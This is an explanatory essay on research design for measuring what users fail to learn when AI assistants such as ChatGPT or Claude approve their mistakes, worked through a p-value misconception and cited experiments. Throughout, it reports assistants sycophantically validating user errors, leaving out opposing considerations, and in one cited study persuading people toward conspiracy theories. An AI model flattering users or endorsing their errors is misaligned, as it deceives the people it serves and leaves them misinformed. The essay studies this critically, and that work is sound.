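# How to measure what people fail to learn when an AI assistant agrees with them

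## What is lost when an assistant approves a mistake

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude to check things like an essay, a calculation or their side of a quarrel. Sometimes the assistant approves a mistake. Since about 2023 researchers have studied how often assistants do this and why, but they know much less about what users fail to learn as a result. The user misses a correction, so measuring the loss means working out what the same user would have known after a different reply.

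A user writing up a study might believe that a p-value of 0.04 means there is a 4% chance that the finding is a fluke, and ask an assistant to check a paragraph that says so. One assistant might reply that the paragraph is clear and accurate, while another might reply that the prose is fine but the sentence about the 4% is wrong, and explain why.

Reading a p-value as the probability that chance alone produced the result is wrong, because the calculation already assumes that chance alone was at work. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines a p-value as the probability of a test result at least as large as the one observed if every assumption behind the test were correct, usually including the assumption that there is no effect. The two probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100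 are right, and counts any p-value of 0.04 or less as a finding. About 36 of the 900 wrong ideas will pass by luck. If 80 of the right ones also pass, 36 of the 116 findings, or 31%, are flukes.

The mistake is a realistic one to build on because experts make it too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found students, clinicians and researchers who read p-values as probabilities of hypotheses. In one of those studies, 80% of methodology instructors misjudged at least one of six statements about a significance test. A person can hold this belief for a whole career, because it doesn't stop their software from running or their papers from being published.

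Suppose there are 200 such users, 100 for each assistant. Two weeks later, they all answer a new question on the same point without an assistant. Of the 100 users who were corrected, 40 get it right, compared with none of the 100 whose paragraph was praised. These numbers are made up, and the zero keeps the arithmetic easy. In practice, a few of the praised users would learn the right definition from a colleague or a textbook.

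### Naming the loss

*Validation* means telling the user, openly or by omission, that their belief, work or conduct is right. An assistant that corrects the commas in the paragraph but leaves the 4% sentence alone implies that the sentence is acceptable. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) classify this behaviour separately, as continuing the conversation without ever addressing the user's error. Validation is a problem only when there was something to correct.

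*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to validate users beyond what the facts support. Researchers have not settled on a definition. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular one, the tendency to favour answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) notes that other studies have applied the term to endorsing users' actions in personal conflicts, supporting their politics, or failing to question how they framed a request for advice. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours count.

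Learning can be measured without waiting for them to agree. Sycophancy is a pattern across many replies, and an assistant may approve a single mistake simply because it is wrong about p-values. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, separate the two and use "pedagogical sycophancy" only for a tutor that endorses a misconception after the student has pushed for agreement. Anyone trying to repair the assistant needs that distinction, but in either case the user leaves still holding the 4% belief.

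*Missed learning* is the gap between what a user knows or can do after one response and what they would have known or could have done after another. In the example, the gap is 40 percentage points. *Missed correction* is the part of that gap where the user keeps an error that the other response would have removed. A user can also miss learning about something they had no error about. For example, a good correction might also teach the user what a confidence interval is, which a user whose mistake was approved might never hear about. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and colleagues (2025) describe the same loss as users missing out on learning opportunities.

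Kasneci and Kasneci draw on a long line of educational research holding that people revise a misconception when something makes them confront it, and they call this "corrective friction". They also report that strong correction can put some learners off and that feedback sometimes makes performance worse. In the invented numbers, 60 of the 100 corrected users still get the later question wrong. Measuring the loss therefore requires finding out how much the correction would have achieved, as well as identifying the error in the paragraph.

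### Why one conversation cannot show it

Each user has two possible results on the later question, one after a correction and one after validation. Statisticians call these *potential outcomes*. Imbens and Rubin (2015) explain in *Causality: The Basic Framework* that they are called "potential" because only one will ever occur, and nobody can observe the other afterward. Here are four imaginary users who all begin with the 4% belief, with both results filled in as if someone could see them.

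| User | Later answer if corrected | Later answer if validated | Does validation cost this user the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | right | wrong | yes |
| Ben | wrong | wrong | no |
| Chloe | right | right | no |
| Dev | right | wrong | yes |

Ben forgets any explanation within days. Chloe starts a statistics course next week and will learn the point whatever the assistant tells her. Three of the four users would answer correctly later if they all used the correcting assistant, which is otherwise the same but points out the error, while only Chloe would if they all used the validating one. The average loss is two users in four, or 50 percentage points.

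Suppose Ana and Ben both use the validating assistant, and a researcher has complete records of both chats. An expert reading them can see that each user made an error and that the assistant let it pass, but not that Ana lost something and Ben did not. The later test doesn't help, because both get the question wrong. They differ in how each would have answered after a correction, and neither was corrected. Van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference* makes the same point with a patient who lives four more years on standard treatment. She would have lived only one more year with the new surgery, but nobody observing her will learn that. At least half of the information needed to determine a treatment's effect on one person is always missing.

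The average is easier to measure. The average of the individual differences equals the difference between the two averages, so a researcher needs only the average result under correction and the average result under validation, and these can come from different people. The two groups must not differ systematically in anything else that affects the answer, which random assignment ensures. There are six ways to assign two of the four users in the table to each assistant. The corrected pair beats the validated pair by 0 points in two of them, by 50 in two and by 100 in two. The average over the six is 50 points, which is the true loss. A single random assignment can mislead badly with four people, but with hundreds the chance differences between the groups mostly even out.

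The error does not even out when users choose their own assistant. If Chloe and Dev take statistics more seriously and prefer a strict assistant, both corrected users answer correctly, both validated users fail, and the apparent loss is 100 points, twice the real one. Recruiting thousands more people who choose in the same way would not reduce the error. This is why Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, could describe a well-designed randomized experiment as a powerful aid to investigating causes. Even so, randomization recovers only the average loss and cannot show that Ana was one of the users who lost.

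### Three other ways to end up knowing less

A user can also go wrong because the assistant introduces a falsehood. Suppose someone with no idea what a p-value is asks for a definition, and the assistant gives the 4% definition. Tests before and after the conversation would show that this person left worse informed. The same tests would show no change in the validated user, who is wrong both times. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, make this distinction between hallucinations, which introduce falsehoods, and sycophancy, which reinforces what the user already believes. They add that true statements can also reinforce a belief. In their mathematical model, the assistant offers examples that fit the user's guess, and the user treats them as a fair sample of the world. Even a user who reasons perfectly from these examples becomes more confident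 in the guess without getting closer to the truth. In the p-value case, the assistant might cite five real papers that make the same mistake.

Decline is different again, because it means losing a skill the person once had. A statistician who could once explain p-values, but no longer can after two years of leaving such things to an assistant, has declined. The user in the example never had the skill. If all 200 users would have failed the question on the first day, the validated group starts and ends at zero, so it has not declined even though it finishes 40 points behind the comparison group. Trattner (2026) argues in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that a worse later result than the alternative would have given does not necessarily mean the person has declined, and that showing a decline takes comparable measurements over time. Trattner's example of evidence that does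 point to a decline comes from colonoscopy, where doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths at a lower rate after AI arrived in their clinics than before (22.4% against 28.4%), though other things may have changed in the same period. People can dispute whether failing to gain a skill is a harm at all, but few would dispute that a doctor losing one is.

The third case is *answer-giving*, in which the assistant does the user's task for them. The user asks for a paragraph on the p-value, the assistant writes a correct one, and the user pastes it in without reading closely. The paper is now right, but the user still misunderstands what the 4% means. Unlike the validated user, who did the work and was wrongly told it was right, this user skipped the work. The two problems therefore need different remedies. A tutor that refuses to hand over solutions addresses answer-giving, but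 it can still tell a student that a wrong solution is right.

Research on learning with AI can easily fail to distinguish the two. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) sort students' conversations into "automation", where the AI does the work for the student, and "augmentation", where it works with the student. The division is sensible for their purpose, but their sorting instructions place students who seek feedback on their own writing or check their work under augmentation. The p-value user would be placed in that category, which sounds like good practice, whichever of the two assistants had replied.

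### Performance and learning

Any measurement of this loss depends on the distinction psychologists draw between learning and performance. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, use *learning* for relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour, the kind that support long-term retention and *transfer*, which means applying what one has learned to unpractised problems. *Performance* is what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and it fluctuates. Either can change without the other. In a classic 1930 experiment, one group of rats found no food at the end of a maze until day 11, and until then they made as many errors as rats that never got any. Once food appeared, their errors dropped at once to about the level of rats fed from the start, which showed that they had been learning the maze all along. The reverse happens when a student crams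 for a test, does well and forgets the material. Practising one thing over and over usually improves performance on the day more than spreading practice out does, but usually produces less learning. People tend to judge how much they have learned by their performance, and so prefer the worse method. In the p-value case, the finished paragraph is performance, because a corrected user can paste in the right definition, hand in a flawless paragraph and remember none of it. To detect learning, researchers need an *unaided test*, taken without the assistant or any equivalent, and preferably a *delayed test*, which is an unaided test given days or weeks later. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, complain that research on AI in education often confuses the two, and cite a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to examine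 student learning but reported gains in academic performance.

Studies that later test people without help mostly examine AI that gives answers. Contractor and Reyes collected 14 randomized trials with unaided tests. All 14 compare students who had AI with students who had none, but this is weak evidence of a gap because they admitted only trials with that comparison. Their second list is stronger evidence, because its six experiments vary how learners use a single AI tool, for example by having a tutor withhold answers, giving learners written guidance or requiring them to take notes. As Contractor and Reyes describe them, none varies whether the assistant agrees with a learner's mistake. Trattner's survey of work on later performance also covers mostly answer-giving, in mathematics, reading and programming, along with a few studies of fact-checking tools.

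Research on validation has the opposite gap, since much of it examines the assistant and leaves out the user. In the review by Ye and colleagues, 44 of 70 papers deal with open agreement with a checkable error and 11 with errors that the assistant does not mention. The reviewers note that most empirical studies do not directly measure how sycophancy affects users' beliefs. A growing number of experiments do study users, but they mostly measure immediate effects. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), for instance, records opinions, confidence and writing in the same session as the chat. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* does follow later effects, as its title indicates, but it measures how people feel about dealing with other people. Neither body of work addresses whether somebody like the p-value user still holds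 the error two weeks later.

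## Choosing what to compare the assistant with

The *comparison condition* is the alternative that a researcher measures the assistant against. The 40-point gap in the p-value example came from comparing an assistant that approves the mistake with one that corrects it, but few people outside an experiment are choosing between those two. Without the assistant, someone with a draft paragraph might have sent it off unchecked, opened a textbook or shown it to a colleague. How much they lose by using the assistant depends on which of these they would have done. They may even gain, since an assistant that approves many mistakes can still leave people knowing more than they would with no help.

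Real assistants are inconsistent, so suppose 100 users show an ordinary assistant the sentence about the 4%, and it approves the sentence for 70 of them and corrects it for 30. As before, 40% of the corrected users and none of the others answer the question correctly two weeks later, which makes 12 correct answers. The table compares these 12 with the results of five alternatives, again using invented numbers.

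| What the 100 users have instead | Right answers two weeks later | The ordinary assistant's 12, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 5 | 7 more |
| The same assistant with less validation (approves 50, corrects 50) | 20 | 8 fewer |
| A correcting assistant | 40 | 28 fewer |
| A textbook | 12 | no difference |
| A colleague | 25 | 13 fewer |

The company that makes the assistant could report the 7 and a critic could report the 28, and both would be right. The company's test, which compares the assistant with no help, is also easy to pass. If 5 users in 100 find the error on their own and a correction works 40% of the time, the assistant passes if it corrects more than one user in eight.

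### What each comparison can answer

Comparing the assistant with no assistant shows how people do with and without it, which is what a school deciding whether to allow it, or a person deciding whether to use it, wants to know. But this comparison measures validation poorly, because the result combines the effects of everything the assistant does. In the table, the net gain hides 70 mistakes that the assistant approved.

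It also matters what people do when they have no assistant. An experimenter can leave the control group with nothing to consult, but outside the laboratory people look things up. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study this with a mathematical model. A person starts with some beliefs, receives advice from an AI system, decides how much further information to pay for, and then acts. The person reasons perfectly and knows how reliable the advice is. Even so, informative advice can make the final decision worse on average than no advice would, because it can leave the person sure enough to stop looking when more looking would have improved the choice. (The model's measure of a decision leaves out the effort saved, which is why a perfect reasoner can do worse on it.)

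Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the world has only two possible states, whatever the choices and payoffs, but that it can happen with three. In their example, someone must decide whether to treat a patient whose condition may be low-risk, severe, or one that makes the treatment harmful. Without advice, the decision-maker pays for diagnostic information before deciding, and some kinds of advice cut that search short. The 4% sentence is either right or wrong, so advice about it could not leave a perfect reasoner worse off. But a real user who takes the assistant's approval at face value does not reason perfectly, and can end up worse off than with no assistant even on a yes-or-no question.

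A developer deciding how an assistant should behave needs to compare it with a version that validates less, which is the realistic alternative for people who will use an assistant anyway. The model, the interface and the time spent stay the same, so any difference comes from whatever the researchers changed to reduce the validation. That change may do more than they intended, because an instruction to agree less often can also affect how much information the replies contain. Batista and Griffiths, for instance, compare versions of an assistant in a rule-discovery experiment. But if both versions approve the 4% sentence, the comparison shows no difference and can't reveal what a correction would have achieved.

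Researchers can measure what users fail to learn by comparing the ordinary assistant with one that corrects errors. The difference between their results is the missed correction, which is 28 users in 100 in the table. The comparison is fair only where an assistant could have recognised the error. An assistant could recognise a mistake about a p-value, but when a user gives their account of a quarrel, the conversation may contain nothing that reveals what they left out.

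Correction does not always teach, so a correcting assistant is not necessarily the ideal, and not every shortfall from it is a loss. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 effects from experiments on feedback, covering 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the feedback interventions made performance worse. Whether the feedback was favourable or unfavourable did not explain this. Feedback tended to work less well when it moved people's attention from the task towards themselves. The experiments measured performance, so even the average improvement does not show how much people remembered later.

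A correction that makes users feel stupid could teach them less than a tactful one, and perhaps less than saying nothing. Suppose a study finds that validated and corrected users do equally badly two weeks later. Validation may not have reduced learning, or the correction may have been useless. A third group with no assistant helps separate these explanations. If the corrected users do no better than this group, the correction failed to teach, and the study has not shown that validation is safe. Researchers can test several wordings beforehand and use the one that teaches best. If they do, they should say that they measured the loss from validation relative to the best wording they tried.

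For factual questions, many people would otherwise use a search engine or a textbook. A university might compare an assistant with these tools to learn what changes when its students switch. A textbook gives every reader the same definition of a p-value, whatever they believe. But a reader who is confident about the 4% has no reason to look up the definition, and one who types the mistaken version into a search engine may find pages that repeat it. Participants told to check the definition will probably learn more than those who just have the book on the desk, though the second arrangement is closer to ordinary life. Reading also takes a different amount of time and effort from chatting, so a researcher can't attribute the whole difference in learning to validation.

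People who bring an assistant a draft, a plan or a quarrel would often otherwise have asked another person. Comparing the assistant with that person suits anyone worried that assistants are replacing conversations in which people used to hear that they were wrong. But people validate each other too. A friend who hears one side of a quarrel may well take that side, and a colleague may be too polite or too busy to query a sentence. The person in the comparison should be someone the user would really have asked. An expert told to find the error is equivalent to an assistant that corrects users, and will make the loss look larger than it is.

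Different users of the same assistant would have done different things without it. If 60 of the 100 would have asked nobody, 30 would have opened the textbook and 10 would have gone to the colleague, the figures in the table give about 9 right answers (3 + 3.6 + 2.5), which is 3 fewer than with the ordinary assistant. This calculation assumes that those 10 would learn as much from a colleague as anyone else would. That's doubtful, because people who ask somebody probably care more about the answer.

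### An experiment with two comparisons in it

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made two of these comparisons in one experiment and got different results. They gave 1,510 adults in the United States ten decisions each, drawn at random from a set of 30. Seven of the 30, such as working out a tax bill or revising a probability after new evidence, had a correct answer. The others included how much of $3 to give a stranger and how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund. All 30 came from earlier work by other economists, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick tasks to suit a result.

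For each decision, participants read a description, answered two comprehension questions and recorded which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned either to make their final choice immediately or to talk first with one of two chatbots for up to four minutes. Both chatbots ran on the same models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, and had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one had an extra line about helping people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The opening message, which participants could edit, mentioned their leaning. Each participant went through all three conditions, on different tasks.

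The baseline chatbot favoured the user's side. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the considerations it raised were supportive. The figures for the more sycophantic chatbot were 59 points and 77%.

To find out how this affected decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned one way with people who leaned the other. Without a chat, the two groups' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. If a chatbot pushes people further the way they already lean, that gap should widen, an effect they call polarization. After the baseline chat, the gap narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations, with each group moving about 0.11 towards the other. On the seven tasks with correct answers, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

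After the more sycophantic chat, the gap between people's choices was 0.03 standard deviations narrower than with no chat, too little to distinguish from no change. But it was about 0.18 standard deviations wider than after the baseline chat. A researcher who had only the no-chat group for comparison might have concluded that even this much sycophancy makes no difference. A researcher who compared only the two chatbots would have found a clear effect, and might have supposed that people were better off without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann raise the same issue about an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts. It compared a sycophantic assistant with an anti-sycophantic one, so it could not show how either compares with no AI.

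Their explanation is that the baseline chatbot mixed its agreement with useful information. People who lean one way have often overlooked reasons to go the other way, so a few opposing points can outweigh many more supporting ones. The evidence fits this fairly well, since the share of supporting considerations predicted the effect on choices better than the chatbot's agreement did, and flattery predicted it least. Anyone measuring missed learning should therefore record which information the replies leave out and focus less on how warm they are.

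Hardly any experts expected this pattern. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect people's choices. Of these, 82.3% predicted polarization. Only six, or 2.4%, predicted both that the chatbot would draw choices together and that sycophancy would work against this. Researchers therefore take a risk if they leave out the no-assistant group because the direction of the loss seems obvious to them.

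A less prominent but more worrying result is that, on tasks without a correct answer, the more sycophantic chat raised people's certainty about their choice by 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for the baseline chat, even though it changed their minds less. On tasks with correct answers, the more sycophantic chat reduced errors by 0.10 or 0.04 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. The baseline chat reduced them by 0.12, which is not clearly different from either figure, so the experiment does not settle whether the extra sycophancy made people less accurate.

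These results probably reveal little about missed learning. Participants made their choices right after the chat, and nobody tested them later. Their errors on the tax problem may have shrunk because they learned how tax bands work or because they typed in the chatbot's number. On 23 of the 30 tasks there was no correct answer, so bringing choices closer together on those tasks did not correct them. The study also did not include an assistant that corrected people, so we can't tell whether the 0.12 is most of what a four-minute conversation can teach or a small part of it. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more damage on subjects closer to people's identity or ego.

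The design could have supported a test of learning with little extra work. Because the researchers randomly assigned which tasks each person discussed with a chatbot, they could have brought the same people back two weeks later, given them new versions of the same ten tasks, and compared their results on the tasks they had discussed with their results on the rest.

### Harm and failure to benefit

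Someone defending the ordinary assistant might say that it left the user no worse off, since the user believed the 4% definition both before and after the conversation. On this view, the assistant at worst failed to help, which is different from doing harm. Philosophers have long disputed this distinction, and much of the dispute depends on the choice of comparison.

According to the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off overall than they would otherwise have been. Ana, from the earlier table of four users, would have learned the right definition from an assistant that corrected her. If she would otherwise have had that assistant, and if knowing the definition would have made her better off overall, the approval she got instead harmed her.

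Ben Bradley objected to this account in "Doing Away with Harm" (2012) with an example. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happier with them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. The account implies that Batman has harmed Robin. Bradley found that implausible, since merely failing to benefit someone is not harming them. He also found faults in the rival accounts, and recommended that moral theorists stop using the notion of harm.

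Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, accepts the conclusion that Bradley found implausible. If the Joker harmed Robin, he did so by preventing a benefit, and Batman prevented the same benefit by changing his mind. So if either of them harmed Robin, both did, though only slightly. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they more readily call an act harmful when they also think it wrong, and Batman may have been entitled to keep his clubs.

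The account also doesn't count every failure to help as a harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides not to. Had he not made that decision, he might never have thought of giving it away, and Robin would be no better off. Hanna compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which need not be the best thing that could have happened. So if the ordinary assistant would otherwise have produced a vaguer approval of the same sentence, then on this account its approval harmed nobody, even if it could have given a good correction.

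In *Harm*, De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues that Hanna's defence fails because the account cannot accommodate the assumptions about well-being that people bring to these cases. That objection also applies here to some extent, since whether Ana is worse off depends on how much her misunderstanding of p-values matters to her life.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) deals with the golf clubs example by making the comparison part of the definition. Whoever measures harm must first name a *default action*. The harm of an action is then the expected amount by which the person would have fared better under the default, counting only the cases in which they would have fared better. Benefit is the same calculation for the cases in which they would have fared worse. Benefit minus harm equals how much better the person fares, on average, under the action than under the default.

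In Richens and colleagues' version of the story, Alice does not give Bob any golf clubs. If the default is that she gives him nothing, she has done him no harm. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands the clubs over, and she harms him by keeping them. A user who asks whether a paragraph is correct seems to be like the customer who has paid, while one who asks only for help with the commas is closer to a friend hoping for a present. Richens and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default and leave the choice to whoever is measuring. In their view, whether an act was harmful has no answer until someone chooses the comparison. *Some Acts Really Harm* takes the opposite view. It defends using the standard account to classify some acts as plainly harmful, and argues against the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who thinks the answer varies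 with context.

Counting harm and benefit separately also shows the individual gains and losses that cancel out in an average. Suppose 1,000 people use the ordinary assistant, and the default is no assistant. The assistant approves the mistake for 700 of them, 35 of whom would have found it on their own. It corrects the other 300, and 120 of them later answer correctly, including 15 who would have found the mistake anyway. So 105 users gain and 35 lose, a net gain of 70, which matches the 7 in 100 in the table. If the default is the correcting assistant, 280 lose and nobody gains. An experiment can measure the net figure, but it can usually only put bounds on how many individuals lost, because each person's outcome can be observed under only one of the two conditions.

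Counting individuals has another problem when there are more than two options. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct an example with three ways of handling tuberculosis and six possible outcomes, ranked from death (1) to a cure without side effects (6).

| Option | Outcomes, with rank |
|---|---|
| No treatment | one-sixth of patients die (1), five-sixths keep a latent infection (4) |
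| Strong antibiotics | half develop extensively drug-resistant disease (2), half recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | five-sixths develop multidrug-resistant disease (3), one-sixth recover without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm when compared with no treatment, and so do weak antibiotics when compared with strong ones. A doctor who followed these counts would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would have. The comparisons form a cycle because the counts give a small improvement, such as avoiding side effects, the same weight as a large one, such as avoiding death. The baseline also changes, from no treatment in the first trial to strong antibiotics in the next.

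Sawant and Stensrud recommend giving each outcome a value and comparing averages, which can't rank the options in a circle. If the values are the ranks from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. The result depends heavily on the values chosen. One reasonable-looking scale puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another reverses the order.

The problem does not arise when a study asks a single question that users get either right or wrong and counts gains and losses equally, because every gain is then the same size. Studies that score essays out of ten or compare several assistants in pairs still have the problem. It is safest to report the average result for every assistant on one scale and to use the same comparison condition throughout.

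A researcher can do all this without deciding whether the approval harmed users or merely failed to help them. Either way, 12 people in 100 answered correctly two weeks later. A researcher who calls the shortfall a harm is also making a claim about what users were entitled to expect, and should defend that claim separately.

The researcher needs to state the alternative and give a reason to think these users could or would have had it. The report should also include what the test was, when people took it, and whether the result is an average difference or a count of people who did worse than they would have with the alternative. For example, the researcher could report that 12 in 100 users of the ordinary assistant correctly answered an unaided question on p-values two weeks after the chat, compared with 40 in 100 after an assistant that corrected the sentence and 5 in 100 with no assistant.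 The developer can act on the comparison with the correcting assistant, while a school deciding whether to allow the assistant needs the comparison with no assistant.

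## Building a task with a known error to correct

To measure missed correction, researchers need people who are wrong about something checkable. A *known misconception* is an error the researchers identified or planted in advance, so that they can score whether people still hold it afterwards.

Suppose researchers at a university want to run the p-value comparison with real students. They ask several hundred students what a p-value of 0.04 means and how sure they are, and keep those who choose the 4% definition. Each of these students writes a paragraph that relies on the definition and shows it to the assistant. The researchers randomly assign whether the assistant approves the definition or corrects it, and keep everything else the same. The students then answer more questions about p-values, and the researchers count how many have dropped the error.

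The count covers only students who began wrong. If 60 of 100 students already know the right definition and a correction teaches it to 16 of the other 40, the difference is 16 percentage points across all 100 students but 40 points among those who began wrong. Researchers have to identify these students from answers given before the chat, because the chat changes who is wrong.

### Finding an error or planting one

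If a list of misconceptions is long enough, almost everyone will believe at least one, so a study can try to correct an error each participant really holds. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, asked adults to rate 16 misconceptions about psychology, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and then worked with the one each person rated highest. They excluded only six people for rating nothing above 50, and the 375 who took part gave their strongest misconception about 90 on average. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, used ten beliefs about money, such as the idea that better-run companies are always better stocks to buy, and did not tell participants that the statements were wrong. Ross and colleagues point out that working with each person's strongest error may make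 a correction look more effective than it would be on a typical one.

The alternative is to give people the error. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a friendly chatbot called Drew made small talk with participants and then made a false statement in a conversation about health and nutrition. Participants rated their belief in it, chatted some more, and then received a correction from Drew, an expert chatbot or a web page. Everyone in such a study holds the same error for about the same time, which makes scoring simple. But a claim people heard from a chatbot a few minutes ago is probably easier to correct than one they have relied on for years. Because all three groups received a correction, the experiment can compare ways of correcting people but can't show what they lose without one. Measuring that would have required a fourth group whose chatbot never returned to the mistake.

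Anyone who plants an error, or has an assistant strengthen one, should correct it before participants leave. This seems possible. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. The researchers then told the people who had heard the case in favour that the model had misled them, and showed them a rebuttal of each false claim. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the experiment.

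A delayed test makes debriefing harder, because debriefing participants on the day would correct the error that researchers want to measure two weeks later. Researchers would have to postpone the debriefing, so they should choose an error that does little harm in the meantime, such as a misreading of p-values rather than a mistake about medication.

### Getting the belief into the conversation

Researchers should record both what people believe and how sure they are, since approval may leave an answer unchanged but make the person more confident in it. One question is rarely enough to measure a belief. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* used several items for each outcome, because single items are often unreliable and other work had linked them to reports of corrections backfiring. To test understanding of p-values, researchers might ask a student to choose a definition, judge someone else's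 sentence and say what a p-value of 0.04 implies about a particular drug trial.

The user then has to tell the assistant what they believe. Bo and colleagues learned this from pilot sessions for *Invisible Saboteurs*, in which students repaired faulty machine-learning models with help from a more or a less sycophantic chatbot. Some pilot users only asked what was wrong with the code, which revealed little about their beliefs, so the two chatbots behaved alike. The same pattern appeared in a check on 160 sample questions, in which another AI model judged which chatbot's answer was more validating. It chose the sycophantic chatbot 90% of the time when the question contained a misconception. For open-ended questions, it chose the sycophantic chatbot 55% of the time and the other 43% of the time, which is not a significant difference.

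The measured effect shrinks if some students never reveal the error. Suppose correction beats approval by 40 points among students who reveal the 4% belief, but only half the students reveal it. The other half receive no approval and get the same reply from either assistant, so the measured gap falls to 20 points. A researcher might then mistakenly conclude that approval does little harm.

Bo and colleagues therefore had students write down their hypotheses about the code before the chat and encouraged them to begin with these. Ross and colleagues instead asked participants to explain why they found their strongest misconception compelling, and the software sent this explanation to the chatbot as the user's first message. When people describe a belief entirely in their own words, the researchers also need to check that it is the kind of belief they want to study. In *Chatbots reduce health-related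 conspiracy beliefs*, a model checked whether each participant's statement was a conspiracy theory, prompted the participant for another if it wasn't, and condensed it into one sentence for the participant to rate.

This has two drawbacks. People who would normally have asked an open question now reveal their mistake, so the experiment measures what happens when users reveal an error, but not how often they do. Writing out the reasons for a belief can also strengthen it. In one of Ross and colleagues' experiments, about 20% of people who only wrote out their reasons, without a chatbot, moved at least five points further towards their misconception on a scale from -100 to 100, compared with 10.8% of people who did an unrelated task. Every group, including any that gets no assistant, should therefore do the same writing task.

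### Changing only the response

Two more groups in the same experiment talked to GPT-4o. One group's chatbot had instructions to persuade users that their belief was wrong, and the other's had instructions to discuss the belief neutrally and help users reflect. Compared with the unrelated task, the persuading chatbot reduced belief in the misconception by about 49 points, while the neutral discussion barely changed average belief. But 27.6% of people in the neutral discussion moved further towards their misconception, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task.

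This is hard to see in the average, which spreads the change over everybody. If an extra 17% of people each became about 14 points more convinced and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 2.4 points. Ross and colleagues measured a rise of that size, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

They suggest that a chatbot which discusses a belief without challenging it may imply that the belief is reasonable. The neutral group's chatbot may also have agreed openly. When they asked GPT-4o five times how far it agreed with each misconception, its answers to several of them ranged from agreement to disagreement, so the neutral group probably got a mixture of replies. Researchers measuring the effect of approval should read the conversations to check that each assistant behaved as assigned.

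Besides challenging the user, the persuading chatbot had arguments based on finance professors' reasoning, which the neutral one lacked, so the 49 points measure the effect of a well-informed correction. Ross and colleagues also dropped people who sent fewer than three relevant messages, but only from the persuading group, where this removed 41 of the remaining 185. Those who stayed may have been more open to changing their minds. This can't explain the whole result, because even if none of the 41 had shifted, the reduction would still have averaged about 38 points. A cleaner analysis would keep everyone randomly assigned to each chatbot.

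### Why a control group is still necessary

A researcher who corrects people's errors needs a control group whose errors are not corrected, because comparing answers before and after can overstate the correction's effect. In Corbett and Tangen's study, some participants had a three-round conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about their misconception, in which the model presented evidence against it. Two months later, their average rating had fallen from 91 to 57. But in a control group that chatted with the same model about an unrelated subject, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats, it fell from 89 to 75. About 14 points of the 34-point drop would therefore probably have occurred without any correction.

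One likely reason is *regression to the mean*. A rating depends partly on what a person believes and partly on their mood, their attention and how they read the question that day. Choosing each person's highest rating out of 16 tends to pick one that was raised by chance, so the next rating of the same statement will usually be lower. The effect can be large. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* examined 34 people in the control group of a health-coaching study who had scored poorly on a measure of physical health. Their average score rose by 8.28 points by the next test, although nobody had coached them.

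When questions are scored right or wrong, lucky guesses can be mistaken for learning. If 100 people who know nothing about p-values each choose a wrong answer from four options and guess again later, about 25 will be right the second time. A before-and-after comparison would count those 25 or so as having corrected their error.

People also do better on a test because they have taken it before or have learned something elsewhere in the meantime. *Neuroscientific studies of intervention for language impairment in children* describes a study in which five-year-olds retested on language after seven months had improved by almost one standard deviation without any treatment. Someone who rates a claim about the brain in a survey might look it up that evening.

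Random assignment deals with all of this because the same drift affects both the approved group and the corrected group, so it cancels out when they are compared. Researchers usually also adjust for each person's starting point. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), for example, predicted each person's final rating from their condition and their rating before the chat. This adjustment makes the estimate more precise and accounts for small initial differences between the groups.

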